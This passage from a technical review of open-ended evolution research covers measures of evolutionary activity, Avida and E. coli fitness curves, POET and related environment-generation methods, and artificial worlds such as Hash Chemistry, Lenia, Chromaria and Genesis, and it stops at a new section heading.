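
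### Passing the test too easily

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley tried to reach class 3 with the simplest models possible. One model has a 256 by 256 grid of hosts, each with a fixed string of 32 bits. Parasites, which also have 32-bit strings, spread across the grid, and a parasite is fitter when more of its bits match its host's. A parasite can displace a neighbour that is no fitter than itself, and occasionally it infects a host that no parasite has reached before. Maley stopped each run when parasites occupied half the grid.

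Diversity rose throughout and new activity stayed positive, which Maley counted as unbounded evolutionary activity. This classification relied on extrapolation, because new activity was still below the shadow model's when the runs stopped, though it was rising while the shadow model's was falling. Maley admitted that nobody would be satisfied with this model as open-ended evolution. The designer supplied all the niches, and nothing the parasites evolved could surprise anyone.

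The model passed because Maley measured it while it was still filling up, and Maley suspected that many other artificial worlds would pass if measured at the same stage. Measuring at that stage is not obviously unfair. Maley argued that the Earth is still filling up too, since most of the sunlight that reaches it goes unused. But if the Earth is still filling up, class 3 may partly reflect how much room a system has left.

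The statistics can also miss real adaptation. In another of Maley's models, the hosts evolve to escape the parasites. A successful mutation spreads quickly, the other side adapts to it, and the mutation becomes a handicap. Useful genotypes therefore die out quickly, and mean activity was lower than in the shadow, where selection played no part. Maley suggested looking for genotypes that become common soon after they appear.

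Stasis creates the opposite error, because if selection preserves a single genotype unchanged, its counter keeps climbing, while in the shadow chance soon eliminates it. To deal with this, Andre Skusa and Bedau later added a class for worlds where activity grows but nothing new appears, and Channon proposed using the median instead of the mean. Geb passes Channon's stricter version of the test. According to Taylor and colleagues, Stout and Spector tried to break the test with systems that were plainly not lifelike, and found Channon's changes particularly important in making it robust. The median can still mislead if selection merely preserves just over half of the components.

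Non-neutral activity, a measure that Droop and Hickinbotham devised in 2012, does not reward stasis. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) applies it to a grid world in which moving simulated mass carries parameters that act as genes. A component adds activity only when its share of the population rises, by an amount equal to the square of the rise. A genotype that grows from 10 to 30 per cent between two samples adds 0.2² = 0.04, and one that stays at 90 per cent adds nothing. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) warns that the result depends on how often the researcher takes samples. An extra sample halfway through the same rise, at 20 per cent, would halve the activity to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

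All these counters require the researcher to choose the components before measuring anything, so they miss the new kind of individual that a major transition creates. David Ackley raised this limitation at the York workshop. He wanted to discover the components from the data instead, by searching at several scales for elements that stay together almost perfectly in space.

Bedau and colleagues noticed the problem in 1998 but expected it to matter less in practice. They argued that someone counting types of cell would still see the origin of multicellular life as a burst of activity among those types. They saw no such burst in Echo and concluded that higher-level innovation was probably not happening there. That may well be true, but the inference assumes that a burst would have been visible, which Ackley doubts.

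### Four measures instead of a class

Assigning a system to a class also does little to help someone improve it. As *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* points out, calling a system open-ended does not explain how it became so. In *The MODES Toolbox* (2018), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues proposed treating open-endedness as a matter of degree and measuring several of its hallmarks separately.

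They replaced the shadow run, which is difficult to build for many systems, with a simpler filter. It keeps a genome only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. The program then reduces each surviving genome to its informative sites, the ones where swapping in a blank instruction would alter fitness. It calculates four quantities from what is left:

- Change is the number of genomes that were not in the previous sample.
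- Novelty is the number that have not appeared in any earlier sample.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any one genome.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the mix of genomes, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each genome's share. Two equally common genomes score 1 bit, but if one of them has 99 per cent of the population, the score is only about 0.08.

Dolson and colleagues first tried these measures on NK landscapes, a standard family of artificial problems. An organism is a string of N bits, and each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and those of K neighbours. With 20 bits, K = 3 and a population of 200, evolution stagnated as expected. Change fell close to zero, all but one of the runs had stopped producing novelty by the end, and complexity reached 20, the maximum for a 20-bit genome.

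The team then penalized organisms for resembling one another. Change and ecology stayed high, but novelty was no higher than before, presumably because the populations were cycling through genomes they had already found. Measuring change alone would not have revealed this.

A higher mutation rate kept novelty going but reduced complexity. Dolson and colleagues thought random drift was keeping new lineages alive long enough to pass the filter. Novelty by this measure therefore does not always reflect adaptation, and the shadow run is the better control in this respect.

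Researchers compared two Avida environments, one without tasks and one that rewarded nine logic operations. Without tasks, complexity rose quickly, fell as organisms evolved shorter ways to copy themselves, and then levelled off. With tasks, it was still rising when the runs ended. Novelty gradually declined in Avida, presumably because beneficial mutations became harder to find.

### Has the curve really flattened?

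Researchers have often judged whether a measure is bounded by looking at a graph. Dolson and colleagues recommended fitting curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting curve has an upper limit. In the same month, several of them, with Michael Wiser and Richard Lenski, published evidence that this method can also give wrong answers.

In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues evolved ten Avida populations for 200,000 generations in an environment that rewarded 77 logic tasks, each up to ten times per organism. They fitted two curves to the logarithm of each population's fitness. Growth slows over time in both curves, only one of which has a ceiling. The curve with the ceiling fitted better for all ten populations.

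The team then took the most common genotype from each population, started ten new populations from it and ran them for another 200,000 generations. Seventeen of the 100 new populations exceeded the predicted maximum fitness, and they came from five of the ten starting genotypes. In the most extreme case, a population that had barely improved for more than 100,000 generations had a descendant that ended up more than 20 million times fitter than the predicted maximum.

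Because Avida's rewards multiply, an organism that performs a new task ten times in a loop can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times fitter. Next to gains that large, the small improvements between them look like a flat line. The predicted ceilings differed enormously among the ten populations, although all ten had the same ancestor and environment. Wiser and colleagues also argue that the lower ceilings cannot be absolute. A chain of viable organisms connects any two populations through their common ancestor, so in principle each could reach whatever the best one reached.

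That argument shows only that a route exists, not how long a population would need to find it, and the other 83 new populations stayed below their ceilings. Wiser and colleagues reply that 200,000 generations is a short test of a limit that is supposed to hold forever. This is fair, but by that standard no experiment could confirm a plateau.

Rising fitness is also weaker evidence of open-endedness than it may seem. Taylor and colleagues mention early results in which fitness kept rising in Avida's default environment with no sign of a limit. But Wiser and colleagues accept that a world like this, where organisms do not alter one another's fitness, must have a best possible genotype. The list of 77 tasks was also fixed, as in the EQU experiment. Their results are good evidence that a run can appear to have plateaued before it has, but much weaker evidence that Avida would keep producing new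 ways of life.

The best evidence for improvement without a visible limit comes from bacteria. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. According to UT Austin, the experiment had reached about 75,000 generations when it moved to Texas in 2022. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it ran for another 7,000 generations there before returning to Michigan State University.

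Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

| | Formula | Fitness at 40,000 | Fitness at 60,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431) | 1.631 | 1.653 | 1.3% |
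| Power law | w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950 | 1.660 | 1.725 | 3.9% |
| Observed | | | | 5.1% |

The hyperbola cannot exceed 1.7007, while the power law has no limit. To measure small differences in fitness, the team ran more than 1,100 competitions between samples from nine of the populations and a strain from generation 40,000. All nine had continued to improve, on average by slightly more than even the power law predicted.

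The shape of the curve gives little information about the cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) analysed the same experiment and found that the slowdown in fitness gains was hardly enough on its own to distinguish between competing explanations, including some in which mutations do not affect one another.

A power law like this one is also nearly flat. Extended to a million generations, it gives a fitness of only about 2.25. The 1998 definition requires unbounded growth to be at least proportional to time, so this curve would count as bounded because its growth keeps slowing. Researchers who call the bacteria's fitness unbounded therefore mean something much weaker than Bedau and colleagues meant when they called the diversity of fossil families unbounded.

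Fitness measurements can also miss novelty entirely. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the flasks all along that neither the ancestor nor the other populations could use. Lenski and colleagues had to leave that population out of their test because the standard competitions no longer worked on it.

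## Systems that invent their own problems: POET and its successors

Avida's organisms ran out of rewards because people had written a fixed list of tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that generates tasks as it runs, by evolving obstacle courses alongside the simulated robots that have to cross them.

The robot is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network reads 24 sensor values and drives four motors at the hips and knees. A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. The walker gains points for the distance it covers, loses small amounts for tilting and effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

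Selection in POET is therefore extrinsic, but the designers left open the series of courses on which walkers would earn their scores.

### The POET loop

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one environment and one agent. The list begins with flat ground and an untrained network. The program then repeats five operations, training the agents on every pass and doing the rest at intervals:

1. **Mutate.** It picks parents at random from the environments whose agents score at least 200, and changes some of their obstacle values to make up to 512 children. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
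2. **Filter.** It discards a child if that agent scores below 50 on it, which suggests the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. This is a minimal criterion.
3. **Keep the most novel.** It ranks the remaining children by how far their obstacle values lie, on average, from those of their five nearest neighbours among present and past environments. Starting from the top, it looks for the best available agent for each child, applies the filter again and admits a few. When the list is full, the oldest pairs leave.
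4. **Optimize.** It trains each agent for one step in its own environment. A step tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
5. **Transfer.** It tests every agent in every other environment, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best newcomer outscores the resident agent, a copy of the newcomer takes over.

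The filter comes from an earlier method in which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley evolved mazes alongside maze-solving networks. In that method, a new maze survived only if some network could already solve it. POET also admits courses that no walker can finish yet, because the 50 points required for admission is far below the 230 required to finish. It relies on training to raise the walkers' scores.

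Transfer was essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without standing up. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the standing walker back to the flat ground, where it replaced the shuffler. It eventually scored 349 there, while the shuffler, given the same amount of training, reached 309. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in their hardest class, which combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

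### Enhanced POET

The original encoding allowed only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size, and its creators acknowledged that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle values with a small evolving network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. At first the network has no hidden units and produces flat or sloping ground. Mutations add units and connections, so later landscapes can be much more intricate, and in principle such networks can describe any landscape.

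That left the novelty ranking with no obstacle values to compare, so Wang and colleagues compared environments by how the agents rank in them. Every current and past agent tries each environment. The program clips very low and very high scores, so that differences among outright failures or among easy successes do not count. It then converts the scores to ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.

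Here is an invented example with five agents, clipping scores at 50 and 300:

| Agent | Gentle slope: score | Rank value | Steeper slope: score | Rank value | Stumps: score | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.5 | 30 | −0.5 |
| B | 280 | 0.25 | 210 | 0.25 | 130 | 0 |
| C | 240 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 170 | 0.25 |
| D | 190 | −0.25 | 110 | −0.25 | 90 | −0.25 |
| E | 120 | −0.5 | 20 | −0.5 | 260 | 0.5 |

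Every agent does worse on the steeper slope, but their order is the same, so the distance between the two slopes is zero. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on a slope but clears stumps. The distance between the gentle slope and the stumps is √(1² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.46. Completely reversing the order would give 1.58, the largest distance possible with five agents. An environment therefore adds a lot of novelty if it rewards a different way of walking, but none if it is only harder.

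This measure needs no knowledge of the obstacles, so it could work in a quite different world. On the original obstacle courses, it took 82 per cent more computation than the hand-designed measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

The third change made transfer stricter. In the original system, a newcomer could replace the resident agent by beating it either immediately or after one training step. In Enhanced POET, it has to pass both tests, each time beating the best of the resident's five latest scores. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 50 to 22 per cent. The stricter rule matched the original's results with about 80 per cent of the computation, which suggests that many of the earlier replacements were due to chance.

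### Counting problems created and solved

To compare the two systems, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- It was neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the agents the run had produced so far, including archived ones.
- Some agent eventually solved it.

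The first condition excludes problems that earlier agents could already solve, and the second excludes impossible ones. The count can never fall, so a stall appears as a flat line.

The original POET kept pace with Enhanced POET at first but flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though more slowly after 30,000. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 25 years on a single core.

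According to Wang and colleagues, the original system ran short of new environments because its encoding offered only a few types of obstacle. Enhanced POET slowed because its courses became harder, so agents needed more training before their environments could produce children. They still expected Enhanced POET to level off eventually, once it had invented everything the walker could physically cross. They attributed this limit to the world of obstacle courses and called the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded".

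The evidence for the first explanation is good but indirect, because the comparison changed the encoding, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together. The new novelty measure and the new transfer rule, tested separately with the old encoding, each produced much the same range of courses as before, so the encoding is the most likely cause. But nobody has tested the claim that the algorithm is unbounded, which would require a richer world.

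ANNECS also measures less than its name suggests. It counts a course whose difficulty is new to the agents, even if the course is just another stretch of jagged ground. A rising count therefore shows that the system is still finding solvable challenges, but not that these are new kinds of challenge.

### Could ordinary training have solved the same courses?

Ordinary training failed on three courses that POET had solved, which suggests that inventing courses was not wasted effort. In the first paper, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on these courses, using the same training method. The best scores from five attempts on each were 18, 40 and 14. The walkers had learned to stop in front of a dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

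They also tried a curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles towards those of the target course. Agents trained this way often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two.

Wang and colleagues tested Enhanced POET more thoroughly. They took 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. On each course they tried direct training and a curriculum that changed flat ground into the target landscape in steps of 2 per cent. They ran both approaches with POET's own training algorithm and with PPO, a standard method in reinforcement learning (training by reward), and made five attempts with each combination, 300 in all. Direct training and the curriculum could both solve early courses, but direct training solved none of the late ones, and the curriculum did significantly worse there than POET.

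POET had a built-in advantage, though, because every target was a course it had already solved. Its creators acknowledged that it might never produce a course someone had chosen in advance. The budgets were also not quite equal. Each attempt received as much computation as POET had spent on the target, its direct ancestors and transfer attempts into them. That seems to leave out the computation used to train the rest of the population, which supplied the agents for those transfers.

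The controls still support a narrower conclusion, that the walker's earlier practice made the difference, because the same training method failed on a late course when used alone but succeeded inside POET. Moving directly from easy to hard courses did not provide the right practice, and nobody could have known beforehand which indirect routes would.

### Specialists, and networks that grow

By the distinctions drawn earlier, POET gained a wide range of competences without gaining much general competence in any one agent. Wang and colleagues took the agents from the first 80 environments solved in one run and tested each agent on all 80 courses. As expected, agents mostly failed on courses created much later than their own, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. Together the agents could solve all 80 courses, but no single agent could solve most of them.

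The agents may have been a bottleneck as well as the environments, because their networks had a fixed size. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) let the walkers' networks gain units and connections during evolution. They compared several versions of this system, ATEP, with Enhanced POET. With its usual network, Enhanced POET's ANNECS count grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, and a network half as wide did much worse. The count for the best version of ATEP, which transferred groups of similar networks between environments, kept rising steadily.

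Nasir and colleagues concluded that fixed networks eventually lack the capacity for harder courses, and that a larger one would only delay the stall. Their results do not fully support this, because the best version of ATEP had fewer units than the other systems for most of the run, so something other than size must have helped. That version also used a different training method and transfer rule, and it tested many more agents. Each system had only two runs, because a run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours.

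ATEP's later agents were less specialized, and they solved nine-tenths of 60 courses from the other systems. But all of these systems used the same two-dimensional walking world and the same body.

### Training one agent on generated levels

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea of generated problems for a different purpose, to train a single agent that can cope with many environments. They call this unsupervised environment design and usually call each environment a level.

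A program that searched only for levels where the agent does badly would soon produce impossible ones. Many methods therefore search for levels with high regret, which is the best achievable score on a level minus the agent's score. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no agent could score higher, and on a level the agent has mastered.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which starts with simple levels, makes small edits to those where estimated regret is high, and trains one agent on the results. In the walking world, it reached courses about as difficult as POET's using less than 0.5 per cent as many simulated steps. But its agent solved only 12 per cent of a new set of extremely challenging courses, and it seldom succeeded on six that POET's specialists had solved. The last comparison is unfavourable to ACCEL because each specialist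 trained on one fixed layout, while ACCEL's agent had to handle new layouts with the same settings. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) suggested combining the methods to produce a population of agents, each robust across part of the range of levels.

Regret is hard to estimate because nobody knows the best achievable score for most levels. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation levels. The estimates tracked how often the agent succeeded more closely than how much it could still learn, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a version with several robots, the leading methods did no better than training on random levels.

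Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. This worked better in all four of their test settings. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also found the existing estimates inadequate and proposed a better one.

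Another difficulty is that the learning problem keeps shifting, because the agent's behaviour determines which levels come next and those levels change the agent (*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, 2026). *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) points out that generating endless random levels is impractical when each test of the agent takes a lot of resources.

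Automatic design had mixed results in the broadest recent comparison. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, using 350 runs. They tested each robot on four sets of terrain and noted which methods were best or not significantly worse than the best. A hand-designed curriculum, which makes the ground harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it struggles, was in this top group in 13 of the 20 cases. ACCEL was in it in 11 cases, and terrain drawn at random from the full range was in it in none.

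Much of the benefit came from training on easy levels. The Go1 robot solved 35 per cent of fairly easy random terrain after training on the full range, 62 per cent after training only on easy random terrain, and 64 per cent with the best adaptive method. Easy levels were not enough for unfamiliar terrain such as regular stairs and trenches, where the robot solved 39 per cent after easy training and 46 per cent after the hand-designed curriculum. In every case the designers fixed the space of possible terrain, which had only eight adjustable features.

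Most of these systems share that restriction. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) predicts that POET "will plateau once the agent can solve all possible terrains", and finds the same limit in AdA, whose agents adapt to new tasks within an episode. One response is to have a language model create the environments, as *LLM-POET* (2024) did for simulated soft robots.

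In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) used a language model to write levels as program code for Craftax, a survival game. Their agent scored 17 per cent higher than agents trained by the best earlier method, and it won some late-game fights that agents trained by other methods always lost. The code could change the landscape and the rules of combat, but it ran on a fixed game engine, and each level's goal was a combination of achievements already in the game.

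*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed game as well. One language model writes complete training environments as programs and learns to solve them. It beat the strongest system trained on a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests. To do this, it needed a memory of earlier environments and documents from a large body of text, so the environments it wrote still drew on material from outside the loop.

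## Running out of possibilities: encodings, environments and niches

Avida's populations ran out of new tasks to be rewarded for, and the first version of POET ran out of new kinds of obstacle. The simplest explanation for such stalls is that the world's rules allow only a limited number of things worth evolving, and evolution finds them all. If so, evolution should continue for longer in a world with more possibilities. Researchers have built several such worlds, and some of them stalled for quite different reasons.

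### Five requirements

Variation, inheritance and selection are enough to make a population evolve, but evidently not enough to keep it producing new things. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposed five requirements for open-ended evolution, and claimed that a system that meets all five will have it:

1. Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce. Tierra and Avida guarantee this by preventing organisms from writing over one another. The protection made long runs possible, but it also isolated the programs and so limited how they could interact.
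2. The medium must allow a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions. Most work on digital organisms has concentrated on how they process information. Living things also evolved new senses and new ways of acting on their surroundings.
3. Parents must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves. John von Neumann worked out one way to do this: the genome serves both as instructions for building the offspring and as a text to copy without interpreting it. Tierra's organisms qualify, although the processor that interprets their genomes cannot evolve. Organisms can also combine, as in symbiosis, which artificial life researchers have explored much less.
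4. Mutations must often lead from one viable individual to another that is about as fit or fitter. Otherwise the population gets stuck.
5. Something must keep driving the population to change. In nature, other evolving organisms do this.

*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2023) lists Taylor's requirements for open-ended evolution alongside four that Maley proposed in 1999. Two of Maley's, unbounded diversity and continuing adaptive activity, are hallmarks of open-ended evolution rather than mechanisms that produce it. The other two are selection and niches that arise within the system.

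Taylor argued for the five requirements from biology and earlier systems but did not test them. The EQU experiment partly tested the need for mutational pathways, since no population evolved EQU once Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding the simpler operations. Other experimenters have changed the size limit on evolving things, or whether organisms can create niches for one another. The case for robust reproduction and for more complex offspring still rests mostly on argument.

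### Counting what can exist

An encoding with k features, each with m distinguishable settings, can describe mᵏ cases. Five features with ten settings each give 10⁵, or 100,000, obstacle courses. A search that never repeats itself will eventually try them all. Adding a sixth feature with ten settings multiplies the total by ten, but the total is still finite.

A shortage of possible genomes does not explain every stall. Tierra's ancestor has 80 instructions, each chosen from 32, so there are 32⁸⁰ genomes of that length, or more than 10¹²⁰. No run could try more than a tiny fraction of them. If Tierra exhausted anything, it was the different ways of surviving and reproducing that those genomes can produce, or just the ways that mutation could reach, and nobody knows how to count either.

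Sayama (2018), in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution*, stated the counting argument in general form. Suppose one possible organism is fitter than all the others. If the number of possible organisms is finite, a search that keeps trying new ones must eventually reach the best. That organism then takes over, and no further improvement is possible. If the number is infinite, the search could continue for ever without finding it. The argument assumes that the fitness ranking never changes. If fitness depends on which other organisms are present, as in rock-paper-scissors, there may be no best organism.

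Sayama's remedy is to let individuals join into groups that reproduce and compete as wholes, as atoms form molecules. If there are n types and a group can contain several copies of the same type, the number of possible groups of size s is (n + s − 1)! / (s! (n − 1)!). With 1,000 types, this gives:

| Members in the group | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 167,167,000 |
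| Any number | Infinitely many |

Sayama calls this jump from a finite number to an infinite one a cardinality leap, after the mathematical term for the size of a set. A second leap, from the infinity of the whole numbers to the larger infinity of the real numbers, would require groups with infinitely many members, which no computer can hold.

### Hash Chemistry

For groups of any size to compete, the program needs a way to score them all. Sayama's model, Hash Chemistry, uses a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. In the model, particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. The program repeatedly picks a random group of neighbouring particles and hashes the list of their types to get a score between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more likely the program is to copy the group and the less likely it is to delete it.

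In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, the populations soon used up all 1,000 single types. But the number of different groups that had reproduced kept rising almost linearly, and the average group slowly grew.

Sayama then replaced the hash with new random scores each time, so that no group was consistently better than another. With an average score of 0.5, every population died out. With scores high enough to keep most populations alive, new groups appeared about three times as fast as in the runs with the hash, but the average group size stopped growing. The number of new combinations can therefore rise without any adaptation. The growth in group size is better evidence that selection had an effect.

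The original model limited how many particles could crowd together, so the number of possible groups was still finite. The size of the largest group fitted a curve with a ceiling slightly better than one without. Sayama (2024), in *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, removed space and the crowding limit. Groups became explicit lists that competed in random pairs. The curve without a ceiling fitted both the largest and the average group size better.

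But that curve follows the logarithm of time, so it is nearly flat. The average is about 5.5 members after 2,000 steps and would take about 36 million steps to reach 20. Like the bacteria's fitness curve, it would count as bounded under Bedau and colleagues' 1998 definition. Diversity also fell, because every group competed with every other and a single type usually dominated.

Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) extended a later version of *Hash Chemistry* in which the groups are connected patches of cells on a grid. The program picks two occupied cells at random, scores the patches they belong to, and copies the winner over the loser, with some errors. When they restricted contests to nearby patches, larger patterns evolved. When they let the outcome of some contests depend on which two patches were competing, more kinds of pattern appeared. But when every outcome depended on the pair, the patterns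 stayed small and simple.

They also enlarged the grid, which tests directly whether a small world causes the plateau. On grids up to 300 cells wide, patches settled at an average of two or three cells, although new patterns kept appearing. On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, a patch of many thousands of cells took over reproduction in more than half the runs. It took over because of its size, not because of a high score. The program chooses cells rather than patches, so a large patch enters more contests and gets more chances to copy itself.

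The size of the grid mattered only because its edges cut off the parts of a growing patch that crossed them, which limited how large a patch could get. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined the opposite edges so that the grid wrapped round, a giant patch took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on the small grids, and filled about 65 per cent of the available space.

### Takeovers in Lenia

Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, has a much richer encoding. Each cell of its grid holds values that change smoothly according to the values around it, and some arrangements form moving, self-repairing patterns that resemble microscopic creatures. In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) gave each creature its own rules, encoded as 135 genes stored in the cells it occupies. Different species could then meet in one world of 512 by 1,024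 cells, with no program to score them.

At a normal mutation rate, copies of the starting creature filled the world and evolution stopped. At five times that rate, many different creatures appeared, until fast-spreading patterns overran them and turned the world into what Chan called "goo". Chan then penalized any pattern so thick that imaginary oxygen could not reach its middle. Other expanding patterns evolved that avoided the penalty, and the runs ended either with those patterns dominant or with total extinction.

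Chan said the experiment had not achieved open-ended evolution. But 135 continuously varying genes allow an enormous number of possible creatures, so evolution is unlikely to have exhausted them. Exploration stopped because one way of life, rapid expansion, displaced the rest. A version that conserves mass rules out that kind of explosive growth, but in an early run a few species and alliances still came to dominate a world that had started with 144 species.

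### Organisms as niches

A world is less likely to end in a takeover if each new organism opens up a way of life for others. Soros and Stanley built Chromaria around this idea. Each creature is a coloured shape that senses the colours under and ahead of it and is steered by a neural network. The first is born at the centre of a white world with a coloured border. Each creature has one chance to plant itself, and succeeds only where the colours it senses are close enough to its own. A creature that succeeds reproduces, and its body stays in place as a patch of colour where others may plant themselves.

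Chromaria meets four conditions that Soros and Stanley consider necessary for open-ended evolution:

- Organisms must pass a non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the first organism must already be able to pass it.
- New organisms must create new ways of passing it.
- Organisms must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- The encoding must put no ceiling on their size and complexity.

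Their 2014 experiment tested one of these, the creation of new opportunities. In ten of the 20 runs, they stopped creatures from sensing one another, which left only the border and the white background to match. Over the course of 50,000 reproductions, all ten normal populations expanded and diversified, and none of the other ten did. The creatures' paths varied about three times as much in the normal runs as in the others.

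This was a true intervention, but its result was almost guaranteed, because creatures that could not sense one another had nothing new to match. We also can't conclude from 50,000 reproductions that the normal worlds would have kept producing novelty.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how closely the colours had to match. They ran each world for 350,000 reproductions and counted how many of 216 colour classes the creatures had occupied:

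| Match required | Runs | Average classes occupied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Gradual, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Great variety, less order |
| None | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then a complete stop |

Without a criterion, the creatures eventually lost the ability even to try to plant, and many just crashed into walls. This supports the claim that when all creatures reproduce whatever they do, no selection maintains their abilities, and mutations gradually destroy them. Soros and colleagues concluded more specifically that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion, but showing that would require a comparison with other forms of selection, such as ranking. Where the creatures occupied all 216 classes, the count could no longer detect anything new.

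*Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) also explores the idea that opportunities must grow along with the things that exploit them, in a model of human technology. A society's technology and its needs are two strings of bits, either of which can change, lengthen or shorten. The society earns more resources when the strings match closely and when the string of needs is long. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Open-ended growth was very rare, and occurred only when needs and technology evolved in response to each other. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions, since a society's income can never exceed the length of its string of needs.

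### Genesis without a fitness function

Genesis uses physical limits instead of an overall score. Each organism has an energy requirement that rises faster than the length of its genome. In the main term of the formula, a genome four times as long needs eight times as much energy. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), which describes the same platform, argues that this is not a hidden fitness score, because the program rejects any offspring whose requirement is over the current limit but gives no advantage to those further below it. On this account, the energy requirement is a minimal criterion, unlike the later step that compares survivors with each other.

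Two more mechanisms help sustain the population. One adjusts the severity of the limits so that between 70 and 90 per cent of organisms remain viable. The other thins out dominant lineages and brings back stored genomes when novelty falls too low. In the experiment where 7 of 12 runs stayed active for 10,000 generations, removing either mechanism raised the failure rate from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent. Evolution continued without a fitness function, but it needed a lot of help from the designer. Twelve runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and Sharma puts it between 30 and 83 per cent.

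Sharma suspected that complexity would rise above its plateau, a score of 140 to 155, if organisms could alter their surroundings (niche construction). In a second experiment, agents could release a long-lasting chemical into the cells around them. In ten runs the chemical built up. In ten sham runs, agents spent the same energy to release it, but no chemical appeared. Comparing the two sets of runs separates the effect of a changed environment from the effect of spending energy.

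After 50,000 generations, the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both groups, scoring 0.068 on a compression-based measure. Sharma concluded that niche construction alone does not break the plateau. The sham runs make this a well-controlled test, but the organisms' complexity was zero in both groups, far below the earlier plateau of 140 to 155. The experiment therefore shows that the chemical did not start a rise in complexity, but not how it would affect a population that had already reached the plateau.

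Sharma then combined the chemical with a scheme that protects new kinds of organism from immediate competition. Real and sham runs began to differ in genome size and number of species, but this test used only two random seeds and 500 generations. In informal follow-up runs, the physics of the world evolved too, and the agents' networks grew to about 467 nodes, versus about 52 in a fixed world. The agents behaved the same way in both worlds. This preliminary result comes from a single random seed, and the extra nodes may be useless material that mutation added and selection never removed.

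### Evolving whole worlds

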